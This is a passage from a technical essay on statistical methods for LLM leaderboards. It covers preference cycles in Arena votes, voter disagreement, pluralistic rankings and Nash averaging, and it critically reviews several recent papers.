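*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports cycles in four of its seven datasets. In Arena's votes on questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. In early text votes, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy formed another cycle. One of the three datasets without cycles covered five more recent text models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek R1.

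Gharat and colleagues wanted to know whether a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model head to head, usually exists. All seven datasets had one, so the cycles occurred only among the models ranked below it. They were not trying to show that the cycles were real. For the early text votes, they included any set of models in which each pair had met at least once, and a cycle can easily arise by chance with so few votes.

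Their table for eight image generators, labelled A to H, shows how small the margins in such cycles can be. B beats D in 52% of votes, D beats C in 52% and C beats B in 51%. To pass a one-sided 5% test, each 52% result would need about 1,700 votes and the 51% result about 6,800. Correcting for having searched 28 pairs would raise these numbers.

In the Hodge decomposition, the cyclic share for the whole table is only 1.3%, about what we would expect from noise alone if each pair had about 1,000 votes. For B, C, D and E alone, the share is about 95%, but their win rates against each other all lie between 48% and 52%, so there is little difference in strength for a score to explain.

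Wang, He and colleagues (2025) developed *Inclusion Arena*, which collects votes inside two apps, almost all of them in a service for chatting with fictional characters. They fitted discs to votes from their site and from Chatbot Arena, using only pairs with more than 2,000 comparisons, many more than in the evidence above. When they plotted the two numbers for each model, the points were more spread out for Chatbot Arena, which they took as a sign of possible cycles there.

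Noise is a smaller problem here, with a margin of error of about two points on each win rate. But a wider spread doesn't necessarily mean cycles, since a disc can also describe models with a clear order. The comparison was also only visual, with no test on held-out votes. When researchers ran such tests on Chatbot Arena's votes, the extra numbers brought almost no benefit.

### Do cycles fade among the strongest models?

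In many games, cycles are most common among middling players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* by Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposes that this is typical of the games people enjoy. Strength must matter in these games so that players feel they are improving, but several styles must also counter one another. At the highest level, few styles remain competitive and the result depends mostly on skill. Cycles are also rare among the weakest players, because there are few ways to lose to everyone. Plotted with strength on the vertical axis and the amount of cycling as width, such a game would look like a spinning top.

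Czarnecki and colleagues report this shape in nine games. They also prove that games in which players can exchange information through their moves must contain very long cycles. If each player can send *n* bits before the result is settled, it is possible to design about 2ⁿ strategies that recognise each other and win or lose according to any chosen pattern, including a cycle. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits. The proof does not apply to preference leaderboards, where the models can't exchange information because neither sees the other's answer.

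Evidence from other games is mixed. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the most cycling at middle ratings in online human games. Most players also had middle ratings, so close matches may have contributed. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found an exception in the programs trained for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, where the number of non-transitive relations was strongly correlated with strength, unlike in the board game Hex.

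None of these studies measured how cycles between language models vary with the models' strength. The cycles that Gharat and colleagues found were below the top model, but that model beat all the others, so it couldn't have been part of a cycle. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, non-transitive verdicts depended on how close the models were in strength, and the closest models on a leaderboard may well be at the top.

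There is no direct evidence of how cyclic the votes between today's leading models are. The newest votes in these studies date from July 2025, sixteen months before Arena's leaderboard of November 2026. Votes on older models give reason to doubt that strong cycles are common at the top, but weak ones would be enough to change the order. The top fifteen models span 34 Elo points. If they were evenly spaced, each would be expected to beat the next in only 50.3% of votes. A departure of two percentage points from that expected rate, which is typical in the older data, would often reverse the result.

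If such departures were independent from pair to pair, nearly 50 of the 455 triples among the top fifteen would be true cycles. This is probably an overestimate, since changes over time and repeated votes by the same people may have inflated the two-point figure. In most of these cycles, the win rates would be within a few points of 50%, so confirming one would take thousands of votes on each pair, far more than the average pair on Arena has.

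## Where disagreement comes from: language, task and voter

When voters disagree with each other, or when models are good at different tasks, pooling the votes can create a cycle that no single voter or task contains. A cycle in the pooled votes therefore doesn't mean that any voter is inconsistent. Disagreement can also leave the pooled win rates in a consistent order, and then a test for cycles won't detect it.

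### How consistent voters make a cycle

Suppose three equal groups of voters each have a clear ranking of the same three models:

| Group's ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Win rate | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

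Different tasks can also produce a cycle, even if all the voters agree on how the models rank for each task. If coding, creative writing and translation each supply a third of the prompts, and everyone ranks the models A, B, C for coding, B, C, A for writing and C, A, B for translation, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of votes. This cycle depends on the mix of prompts. If coding rose to 60% and the other tasks fell to 20% each, the cycle would disappear, because A would beat B and B would beat C in 80% of votes, and A would beat C in 60%.

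The invented table, in which A beats B in 70% of votes, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 55%, could also come from voters who are each consistent. For example, 30% of voters could rank the models A > B > C, 30% B > C > A, 25% C > A > B and 15% A > C > B.

If each voter ranks the three models consistently, the win rates around a cycle can add up to at most 200%, because a single ranking agrees with at most two of the three results. This assumes that ties count as half a win and that the same mix of voters and prompts judges every pair. The invented table's win rates add up to 185%, but three win rates of 70% would add up to 210% and need another explanation, such as a judge that changes its criteria from pair to pair.

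### Disagreement that leaves no cycle

If half the voters rank the models A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every win rate is 50%. One score per model fits these results perfectly, and the leaderboard shows a three-way tie even though no voter considers the models equal.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank the models alphabetically and 40% rank them in reverse, so the earlier letter wins every pairing with 60% of votes. In a second population, ten equal groups each rank the models differently, but the win rates are the same. Bradley-Terry ranks the models *a* to *f* in both cases, because pooled win rates cannot distinguish the two populations. Every user's favourite is among the top three in the second population, whereas in the first the top three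 are the models that 40% of users like least.

Win rates can also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of users choose A over B 82% of the time, and the other 40% choose B over A 95% of the time. A wins 51% of votes. But if a user's log-odds measure how strongly they prefer one model, the average preference favours B by 0.27, because the minority's preference is stronger.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that one vote per user can't reveal the average strength of users' preferences, however many users vote. A 51% majority could come from users with strong opposing preferences or from users who are all nearly indifferent. Recovering the average requires repeated votes from the same user on the same task and pair of models, although the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest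 gap between models. The analysis assumes that more consistent voters have stronger preferences, but some may be more consistent because they read the answers more carefully.

### Five rankings against one

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that disagreement makes a single Arena ranking a poor guide to what users want. They analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They fitted a global Bradley-Terry ranking and separate rankings for languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these, leaving out any group with fewer than 50 votes. This produced 389 rankings.

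The measure of success is coverage. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winning model a probability of at least 1 − λ, where λ is a margin of error chosen in advance. If λ is 0.35, for example, the ranking must have given the winner at least 65%. A portfolio is a set of rankings, and it covers a vote if any of its rankings does.

Moondra and colleagues used a greedy algorithm to build a small portfolio. It starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the ranking that covers the most remaining votes. They also used integer programming to search for the smallest portfolio, which sometimes had one fewer ranking.

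Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same margin. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the apparent noise in the global ranking comes from groups with coherent but conflicting preferences, and that language plays a large part in dividing them.

These figures are much weaker evidence than they seem, because a portfolio gets credit for a vote even if the ranking that matches it has nothing to do with the voter. One ranking and its reverse, both with very wide gaps between scores, would cover every vote. Five confident rankings that each order the models at random would cover about 97%, since each has an even chance of favouring the winner and all five would be wrong only one time in 32.

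At a margin of 0.35, the greedy algorithm chose the rankings for Thai, creative prompts in Dutch, maths in Japanese, coding in Arabic and domain knowledge in Romanian. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) lists English, Polish, Russian and Chinese as the four most common languages in the dataset, and none of the five groups is in any of these. Most of the votes the portfolio covers must therefore come from outside the five groups.

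Overconfidence also raises coverage. If A beats B in 60% of votes, a ranking that gives A a 60% chance covers none of the votes between them at a margin of 0.35, while a ranking that gives A a 99% chance covers 60% of them. Multiplying all the global scores by 100 would leave the order unchanged but raise the coverage from 21% to more than half.

The rankings for language groups also had lower log loss than the global ranking, and log loss does penalise overconfidence. But Moondra and colleagues measured it on the same votes they used to fit the rankings, and a ranking fitted to one group's votes will almost always fit those votes better than one fitted to everybody's.

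### Cancelled votes and inflated scores

Moondra and colleagues report, as further evidence of conflict, that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair of models. A 64% win rate would produce this figure, because in every 100 votes the 36 for the losing model cancel 36 for the winner. The voters could form two opposing camps, or each could prefer the better model 64% of the time. If votes simply followed the global scores, with equal numbers for every pair, roughly three quarters would cancel.

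The spread of scores was also about 100 times wider within language groups than in the global ranking, according to the abstract. Moondra and colleagues interpret this as agreement within each group. But the global scores span 277 Elo points, and a spread 100 times as wide would imply odds of about 10⁶⁹ to 1 between the best and worst models. Scores become this extreme when a model has only a few votes and has won or lost all of them, because no finite score is then the best fit under the Bradley-Terry model. In a group with 50 votes on 52 models, the average model appears in only about two votes.

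Small groups can also lack the comparisons that a ranking needs. Moondra and colleagues give an example from creative writing in Italian, where voters preferred a Llama 4 model to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an Amazon Nova model. No vote compared a model from the first pair with one from the second, but the fitted ranking still ordered all four.

A comparison with random groups could settle whether small samples explain the wide spread of scores. Moondra and colleagues included random groups, whose scores were much closer together than those of the language groups, but they don't say how large the random groups were. If the random groups were larger than the language groups, their scores would be closer together for that reason alone.

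The claim that Arena's top 50 models are "statistically indistinguishable" rests partly on a conversion error. In May 2026, those models were within 50 Elo points of each other, which Moondra and colleagues convert to a win rate of 53%. The correct figure is 57%. They define 400 points as odds of 10 to 1, but their conversion table uses *e* in place of 10. With that table, even the widest gap in their global ranking would give a win rate of only 67%, yet they report that the ranking gave the winner at least a 70% chance in about a tenth of votes. In that ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro is first and GPT-4o mini is 50th, 268 points behind, so Gemini should win 82% of votes between the two.

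Language may still matter a great deal. Grok 4 ranked third globally but last when only votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa, were counted. The low rank could reflect a real weakness or too few votes, and only a control group of the same size could show which.

Rankings for individual voters have the same problem. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 early Arena users who had each cast at least 25 votes. With Bradley-Terry, the users' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the global ranking. With Elo on the same votes, the average was 0.43, so the votes must contain a shared order that the Bradley-Terry fits missed. The average user had submitted 59 different prompts, which is very few for ranking about 20 models. The study did not simulate users who share the global preferences and cast equally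 few votes, so neither correlation shows how much people really disagree.

### A ranking that represents minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single leaderboard but design its top places on the assumption that a user will try the first few models and keep the best. A list of *k* models is locally stable if no model outside the list is preferred to all *k* by more than 1/*k* of users. A ranking is locally stable if its top one, top two and so on are all locally stable.

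In the six-model example, 40% of users prefer *f* to all of the top three models, *a*, *b* and *c*, which is more than the one-third limit. Moving *f* into third place fixes this, because the top three then include every user's favourite. Bradley-Terry leaves *f* out of the top three because it favours models with a high average win rate, so the majority's second and third choices rank above the minority's first choice.

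Their method repeats three steps:

1. Find a random mixture of small sets of models that is close to stable, so that no other model appeals to too many users.
2. Choose the set from this mixture that leaves the fewest users poorly served. A user is well served if the best model in the chosen set is at least as good, in that user's opinion, as the best in a randomly drawn set at least about a quarter of the time.
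3. Put the well-served users aside and repeat the process for the others, with sets about half as large.

To produce a ranking, Haghtalab and colleagues run this procedure for lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 models and so on, and add the new models from each list in turn. They prove that, for any model outside the top *k*, at most about 64/*k* of users prefer it to every model in the top *k*. This bound is 100% or more when *k* is 64 or less, so it rules nothing out for lists that short. The case for using the method on a top ten therefore depends on experiments.

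Haghtalab and colleagues compared the new ranking with the Bradley-Terry ranking on simulated users based on Arena data. They ranked the top 20 models separately for each of 20 prompt categories, then generated users whose rankings varied around these. The Bradley-Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and top five when users stayed close to their category's ranking, and for the top five when they varied moderately. It was stable when they varied widely. The new ranking and a simpler version that adds one model at a time were stable in every case.

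The failure of local stability did little harm to the users concerned. An older preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was the favourite in two categories, which supplied 30% of the simulated users. Bradley-Terry ranked it sixth, so the share of users who preferred it to every model in the top four or top five exceeded the permitted 25% or 20%, respectively. But the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, and it was the second choice in the larger of the two categories. Local stability counts all users who would prefer a missing model, even if their preference is slight.

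Unlike voting rules that use only pooled win rates, the method also requires a record of which votes came from the same person. In one run, 39,080 simulated users were asked for up to 95 comparisons each, with a median of 24. The simpler version had a median of 5 but needed 74,150 users, and has no comparable guarantee. By comparison, early Arena users had cast fewer than three votes each on average.

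### Several orderings inside one judge

A single language model's choices can also look like the votes of a divided group. Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare pairs of items from four sets of 50. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a self-driving car should sacrifice. Each model saw every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

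For nearly every model and task, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than a single ordering with independent noise would explain. This held when Chawla and colleagues analysed each version of the instructions and each presentation order separately. They then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, an ordering is drawn at random with fixed weights, and the answer is then either a coin toss or a draw from that ordering's Bradley-Terry probabilities.

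In a check for overfitting on pairs left out of the fit, the mixture usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and cities. Fitting several orderings therefore does not always improve prediction. For example, OLMo 3 7B's choices between cities produced nearly five orderings, even though the gains for cities were small at best.

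Some of the orderings reflect confusion rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest American city, 41st in its main ordering but third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated errors could produce the same pattern as several orderings.

None of these tasks involved judging chatbots' answers, so the implications for machine judges are tentative. If a judge switches between standards from one call to the next, its average verdicts can form a cycle, just as the votes of a divided population can. More calls would then measure the cycle more precisely but not remove it. A better remedy is to ask about each standard, such as accuracy or brevity, separately and rank the models on each.

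A judge with a single ordering could produce a leaderboard without cycles, but only by ignoring minority preferences. In the moral dilemmas, human choices split into three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest favoured children and pregnant women, while the second favoured law-abiding and high-status people. Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering, which resembled the largest human one.

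### When to publish several rankings

An operator who suspects disagreement should choose the groups before looking at the results, using information recorded independently of the vote. Prompt language and task category are the obvious candidates, and with account identifiers the operator can also study differences between voters. The operator should start with a few large groups, because crossing ten tasks with dozens of languages creates hundreds of groups, and some will look unusual by chance.

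The table shows how precisely a group's votes can rank 20 closely matched models that meet equally often:

| Votes per model | Total votes in the group | 95% margin on one model's lead over another |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | ±94 Elo points |
| 400 | 4,000 | ±47 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | ±30 |
| 4,000 | 40,000 | ±15 |

The margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 40% wider than the margin for either group alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 55% in one group and 45% in another, a study needs about 390 votes in each group on that pair of models. Moondra and colleagues' whole dataset has about 3,400 decisive votes per model, so only the largest language groups could have enough votes for their own rankings.

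The next step is to check whether the groups' rankings differ by more than chance. The operator can shuffle the group labels among votes on the same pair of models, so that each group keeps its number of votes per pair, then refit the rankings and repeat this many times. If the real groups differ no more than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence for splitting the leaderboard. If votes can be linked to accounts, the operator should shuffle whole accounts rather than individual votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, warns that resampling individual votes ignores repeat voters.

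The operator should then fit the global and group rankings to some users' votes and compare their log loss on votes from other users. Rankings for small groups do better in this test if the fit pulls their scores towards the global ones.

A separate ranking for a group is worth publishing if it predicts that group's new votes better than the global ranking does, and if the difference would change which model someone chooses. Readers also need to know which ranking applies to them, which is easy with language or task but much harder with groups defined by taste. If a cycle in the pooled results disappears within every task, separate task rankings are more informative than any single order. If the cycle remains within tasks, the leaderboard operator should look for disagreement among voters or inconsistency in the judge.

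## Rating models by Nash averaging

A round robin weights every opponent equally, so entering copies of one model can change the order of the others. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the results to weight each opponent. It finds a mixture of models that no single model beats on average, then rates every model against that mixture.

### A game played on the results table

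The calculation has five steps:

1. Convert every win rate to log-odds, as in the Hodge decomposition. Let *L*ᵢⱼ be the log-odds of model *i* beating model *j*, with 0 for a model against itself.
2. Imagine two players who each choose a mixture of models, meaning a probability for every model. Each draws a model from their own mixture. The first player receives the log-odds of winning with that model, and the second player loses the same amount.
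3. Find a mixture that is a Nash equilibrium, so that when both players use it, neither gains by switching to another.
4. If several mixtures qualify, take the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible.
5. Rate each model by its expected log-odds against the chosen mixture.

In symbols, the first player chooses a mixture *p* to solve

max over *p*, min over *q*, of Σᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢⱼ*q*ⱼ

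where *q* is the second player's mixture. The players have the same choices and opposite payoffs, so neither can guarantee more than zero. A mixture *w* is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no model has positive expected log-odds against it. Steps 3 and 4 together become one optimisation problem:

maximise −Σᵢ *w*ᵢ ln *w*ᵢ

subject to Σⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ ≤ 0 for every model *i*, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1

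The constraints are linear, so standard linear-programming software can find an equilibrium quickly, even for hundreds of models. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest entropy is a convex problem with exactly one solution.

The left-hand side of each constraint is a model's rating, so no rating can be above zero. The average of the ratings, weighted by the mixture, equals the mixture's expected log-odds against itself, which are zero. Every model with positive weight must therefore have a rating of exactly zero.

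### The three-model table

In the invented table, A beats B in 70% of votes, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 55%. All three models have positive weight in the equilibrium, so all three ratings are zero. For A's rating to be zero, its expected gain against B must cancel its expected loss against C:

0.847 × (weight of B) = 0.201 × (weight of C)

In the same way, B's loss to A must cancel its gain against C, so 0.847 times A's weight equals 0.405 times C's. Each weight is therefore proportional to the log-odds between the other two models:

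| | Log-odds between the other two | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.405 (B over C) | 0.28 | 0 |
| B | 0.201 (C over A) | 0.14 | 0 |
| C | 0.847 (A over B) | 0.58 | 0 |

A model's weight does not measure its quality. C has the largest weight because the result between A and B is the most lopsided. If A's win rate against B rose from 70% to 90%, A's weight would fall from 0.28 to 0.14, even though A had improved and nothing else had changed. The mixture must keep A's rating at zero, so C, which beats A, gets more weight when A beats B more often.

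Bradley-Terry ranks the models A, C, B, but Nash averaging gives a three-way tie. Against the equilibrium mixture, each model would win close to half of the votes. B, for example, would win 50.3% rather than exactly half, because averaging log-odds differs slightly from averaging win rates.

### Copies and weak entrants

The main argument for Nash averaging is clone invariance, the property that adding a copy of a model leaves the other ratings unchanged. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate it with three models in a cycle, each beating the next with log-odds of 4.6, or about 99% of the time. Every model's average log-odds are zero. They then add a second copy of C:

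| | Average, three models | Average with a copy of C | Nash weight with the copy | Nash rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Copy of C | – | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

B now seems the best model by plain averages, but only because the model it beats appears twice. The invented table has the same weakness. Adding one copy of C moves B from last place to second in the Bradley-Terry ranking, and adding two moves it to first, with an average win rate of 52.5% compared with 51.25% for A.

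Nash averaging avoids this because copies have identical results. The mixture can divide C's weight among its copies in any way without changing any model's expected log-odds, so it is still an equilibrium. The maximum-entropy rule divides the weight equally.

This argument does not always hold when the original table has more than one equilibrium. Suppose A and B draw exactly, while A beats D in 60% of votes and B beats D in 90%. Any mixture of A and B is then an equilibrium. The greatest-entropy rule gives A and B half the weight each, and D's rating is −1.30. If someone adds a copy of A, the rule gives A, its copy and B a third of the weight each, and D's rating rises to −1.00. Exact draws between leading models are rare in large samples, so this seldom matters in practice.

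Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid the problem by not choosing an equilibrium. Their method solves a series of linear programmes, each of which minimises the highest remaining rating and then fixes it. In the example, D's rating is −2.20 with or without the copy. When a table has only one equilibrium, the method gives the same ratings as Nash averaging. It also works for games in which one player's gain is not the other's loss. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the greatest-entropy rule can fail in such games.

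Adding a weak model doesn't change the other models' Nash ratings either. If the new model has negative expected log-odds against the existing mixture, it gets no weight. An operator can therefore include old and small models without affecting the ranking of the top models.

### Purely transitive and purely cyclic tables

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Nash averaging gives the same order and gaps as Bradley-Terry at one extreme, where one score per model fits the log-odds exactly. The expected payoff is then the first mixture's average score minus the second's, so each player does best by choosing only the top-scored model, or an equal mixture of the top models if several tie. A model's rating is therefore its own score minus the top score.

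At the other extreme, every model's average log-odds are zero. Equal weights are then an equilibrium, and since no mixture has greater entropy, Nash averaging chooses them and rates every model zero. Equal weights are an equilibrium only in this case, because otherwise a player facing them would gain by choosing a model whose average is above zero. There is no general formula for the ratings in tables between the two extremes.

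### The Atari re-evaluation

The method can also rate agents against tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published results on 54 Atari video games for 20 agents, including a human and a program that acted at random. They rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. In the equilibrium, one side chooses a mixture of agents to maximize the score, and the other chooses a mixture of games to minimize it. Each agent's rating is its average score on that mixture of games.

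The human player tied for first with the other agents that had positive weight. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had seemed better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited programs. The tie shows only that no program outscored the human on one especially hard mixture of games, not that they were equal across Atari. Balduzzi and colleagues also used whichever equilibrium their solver returned, which may not have been the one with the greatest entropy. DeepMind's Agent57 has since outperformed the human benchmark.

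Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, ran a similar analysis of eight programs on 54 Atari games, then added a human player and a random one:

| Agents | Tied for first | Games with positive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Eight programs | A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow, Dueling DQN | Assault 0.36, Boxing 0.29, Breakout 0.26, Venture 0.09 |
| With the human and random players | A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow, human | Montezuma's Revenge 0.40, Breakout 0.39, Gopher 0.17, Asterix 0.03 |

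Each analysis gave zero weight to 50 of the 54 games, and only Breakout had weight in both. Dueling DQN lost its share of first place when the two players were added, although neither was a copy of an existing player. Part of the change may come from the rescaling, since a new highest or lowest score in a game changes the other players' rescaled scores. Without rescaling, the equilibrium would have put all its weight on Skiing, where the scores are large negative numbers.

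### Whose needs the weights reflect

Lanctot and colleagues object that this weighting is adversarial. Rainbow beat each of the other seven programs on a majority of games, but Nash averaging placed it level with three of them. They found the same pattern in AgentBench, which tests language models on eight tasks such as using databases and shopping online. The equilibrium gave no weight to six of the tasks and put 86.5% of its weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo then tied for first place.

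Few users need a model for the mixture of tasks that best exposes the leader's weaknesses. On a leaderboard that compares models with each other, the method weights opponents instead of tasks, and those weights have just as little to do with how people choose a model. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that the method takes control away from the user and call it "a harsh master". Its advantage is that developers can't improve a rating by adding easy tasks or copies of existing ones. An operator who knows what users need should set the weights to match, but must then find another way to check for duplicates.

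### When a small change moves the ratings

The equilibrium can change suddenly when the win rates barely move. Balduzzi and colleagues show this by adding a small transitive part, of size ε, to a purely cyclic table:

| | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| A over B | 1 + ε |
| B over C | 1 + ε |
| C over A | 1 − 2ε |

When ε is below one half, the three models form a cycle. A and C each have weight (1 + ε)/3, B has weight (1 − 2ε)/3, and all three ratings are zero. When ε is above one half, A beats both other models and gets all the weight. B's rating is then −1 − ε, and C's is 1 − 2ε.

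When ε rises from 0.49 to 0.51, B's rating drops from 0 to −1.51, or 262 Elo points, even though no win rate changes by more than one percentage point. A beats B in about 82% of votes throughout, and C's win rate against A falls from 50.5% to 49.5%.

A change in who votes could cause such a jump. In an example from *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, English-speaking voters rank three models consistently, while Spanish-speaking voters' preferences form a cycle. The groups disagree only about the first and third models, and within each group the preferred model in any pair wins 80% of the time. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the first model beats both others, and Nash averaging rates the second 241 Elo points below it. If their share falls to 49%, Nash averaging rates all three models equally.

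The mixture is more stable than the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if every log-odds estimate is within some distance of the truth, no model's true expected log-odds against the estimated mixture can exceed that distance. In the ε example, the best reply to the mixture calculated at 0.49 wins only about 50.5% of the time at 0.51. This stability helps someone who wants a mixture of good models, but it doesn't make the published ratings reliable. Balduzzi and colleagues call the guarantee "quite weak" and note that a smoothed equilibrium would be more stable but would lose clone invariance.

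### Ties and near-copies

Every model with positive weight has a rating of zero, so a cycle at the top always produces a tie. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that an equilibrium is a mixture exactly when no option beats all the others. If there are no exact draws, such a mixture contains at least three options, so a Nash leaderboard has either one leader or at least three.

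Marris and colleagues defend such ties. On the 18 tasks in LiveBench, their ratings tied GPT-4o for first with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and each was strong on different tasks. They argue that ranking such models requires further assumptions about which tasks matter. This argument is reasonable when the models have different strengths, but less persuasive when a 51% win rate creates the cycle, because one of the tied models can then lose heavily to another. In the ε example, B ties with A at 0.49 even though A wins 82% of the votes between them.

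Another objection is that exact copies rarely occur. Developers are more likely to enter slightly different versions of a model, and even identical models will have different win rates after a limited number of votes. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), which concerns scoring text responses, calls exact clone invariance a very weak guarantee for this reason. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which near-copies get nearly equal scores and adding one barely changes the other scores.

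Nash averaging often meets this standard. Suppose we add a new version of C to the invented table, and it matches C's results against A and B but beats C in 51% of votes. A, B and the new version are all rated zero, and the old C drops only to −0.02, or about 4 Elo points. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proves that, in a closely related method, adding versions that do no better than the original against any opponent leaves the other models' weights unchanged. The same argument works for Nash averaging with log-odds.

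The protection fails when sampling noise makes a copy look better than it is. Suppose A is truly the best model but beats C in only 52% of votes, and every pair has 400 votes. A single entry of C has about a 20% chance of beating A in the sample. If C's developer enters five copies, there is about a 67% chance that at least one beats A, in which case A loses its sole lead.

In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the lottery-ticket effect. They prove that it can reward developers for entering copies on a Bradley-Terry leaderboard, even if one score per model describes the voters perfectly. They propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. If the fitted scores contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores, so a lucky copy no longer helps.

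### When one model beats all the others

If one model beats every other model, Nash averaging gives it all the weight, and each model's rating is its log-odds against that model. The result is a leaderboard with a fixed baseline. For example, if A beat C in 55% of votes instead of losing to it, the ratings would be 0 for A, −0.20 for C and −0.85 for B. C would rank above B, although B beats C in 60% of votes.

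This may be the usual case, since all seven datasets that Gharat and colleagues examined had a model that beat every other. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, a similar equilibrium calculated from Arena's votes put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the strongest model can also be a poor baseline.

Rating every model against a single model also wastes most of the votes. With 427 models, only 426 of the 90,951 pairs would affect the ratings. At about 100 votes per pair, the 95% margin of error on a rating close to the leader's would be about ±70 Elo points, twice the 34-point spread of Arena's top fifteen. Bradley-Terry uses every vote and is far more precise. When there is a clear winner, Nash averaging identifies it correctly but is a poor way to rank the other models.

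### Resampling the votes

The bootstrap is the simplest way to estimate uncertainty in the weights and ratings. The analyst resamples each model pair's votes with replacement, keeping the number of votes the same, then recalculates the log-odds, the equilibrium and the ratings. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each weight and rating gives its interval. If the votes carry account identifiers, resampling whole accounts is better.

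In the invented table with 100 votes per pair, about 80% of the resamples would keep the cycle and rate all three models zero. In nearly all the others, A would tie or beat C, and B's rating would usually fall below zero. B's 95% interval would run from about −1.04 to 0, a width of 180 Elo points. Most of B's ratings would be exactly zero and most of the rest near −0.85, so their average would not represent either group.

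With 1,000 votes per pair, almost every resample would contain the cycle. The intervals for the ratings would shrink to a single point at zero, while B's weight could still be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.21. The analyst should therefore report both weights and ratings, along with the share of resamples in which each model ties for first. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* gives average weights with standard errors from 200 resamples, but an average of 0.5 alone could mean half the weight in every resample or all the weight in half of them.

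Sparse data still causes some problems after resampling. A pair with few votes will often have a win rate of 0% or 100% in a resample, so the result depends partly on what value the analyst substitutes for the infinite log-odds. Pairs with no votes are worse, because if the analyst treats them as draws, a weak model that was never compared with the leader can tie with it. Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable near points where a tiny change in one win rate switches the equilibrium.

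### The equilibrium as a training target

The same kind of equilibrium can serve as a goal for training a language model when preferences are cyclic. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the usual score for each response with a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. They train the language model towards a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time, using win probabilities instead of log-odds as payoffs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, split the predicted preference into a single score and a cyclic part. Their training emphasises the score at first and gradually brings in the cyclic part. With a small Gemma model predicting preferences, the split achieved an average accuracy of 57.6% on the RewardBench 2 test, compared with 56.4% for the best alternative.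 The gain is not clear evidence of cycles in human preferences, because the supposedly cyclic part may also have captured ordinary differences in quality. The equilibrium is also sensitive to the mix of voters, so *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) trains against a range of possible mixes.

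## Rating models and prompts together

Nash averaging starts from win rates that the operator has already averaged over all prompts, so the most common kinds of prompt get the most weight. Copying a prompt can therefore change the models' Nash ratings, although copying a model rarely changes the other models' ratings.

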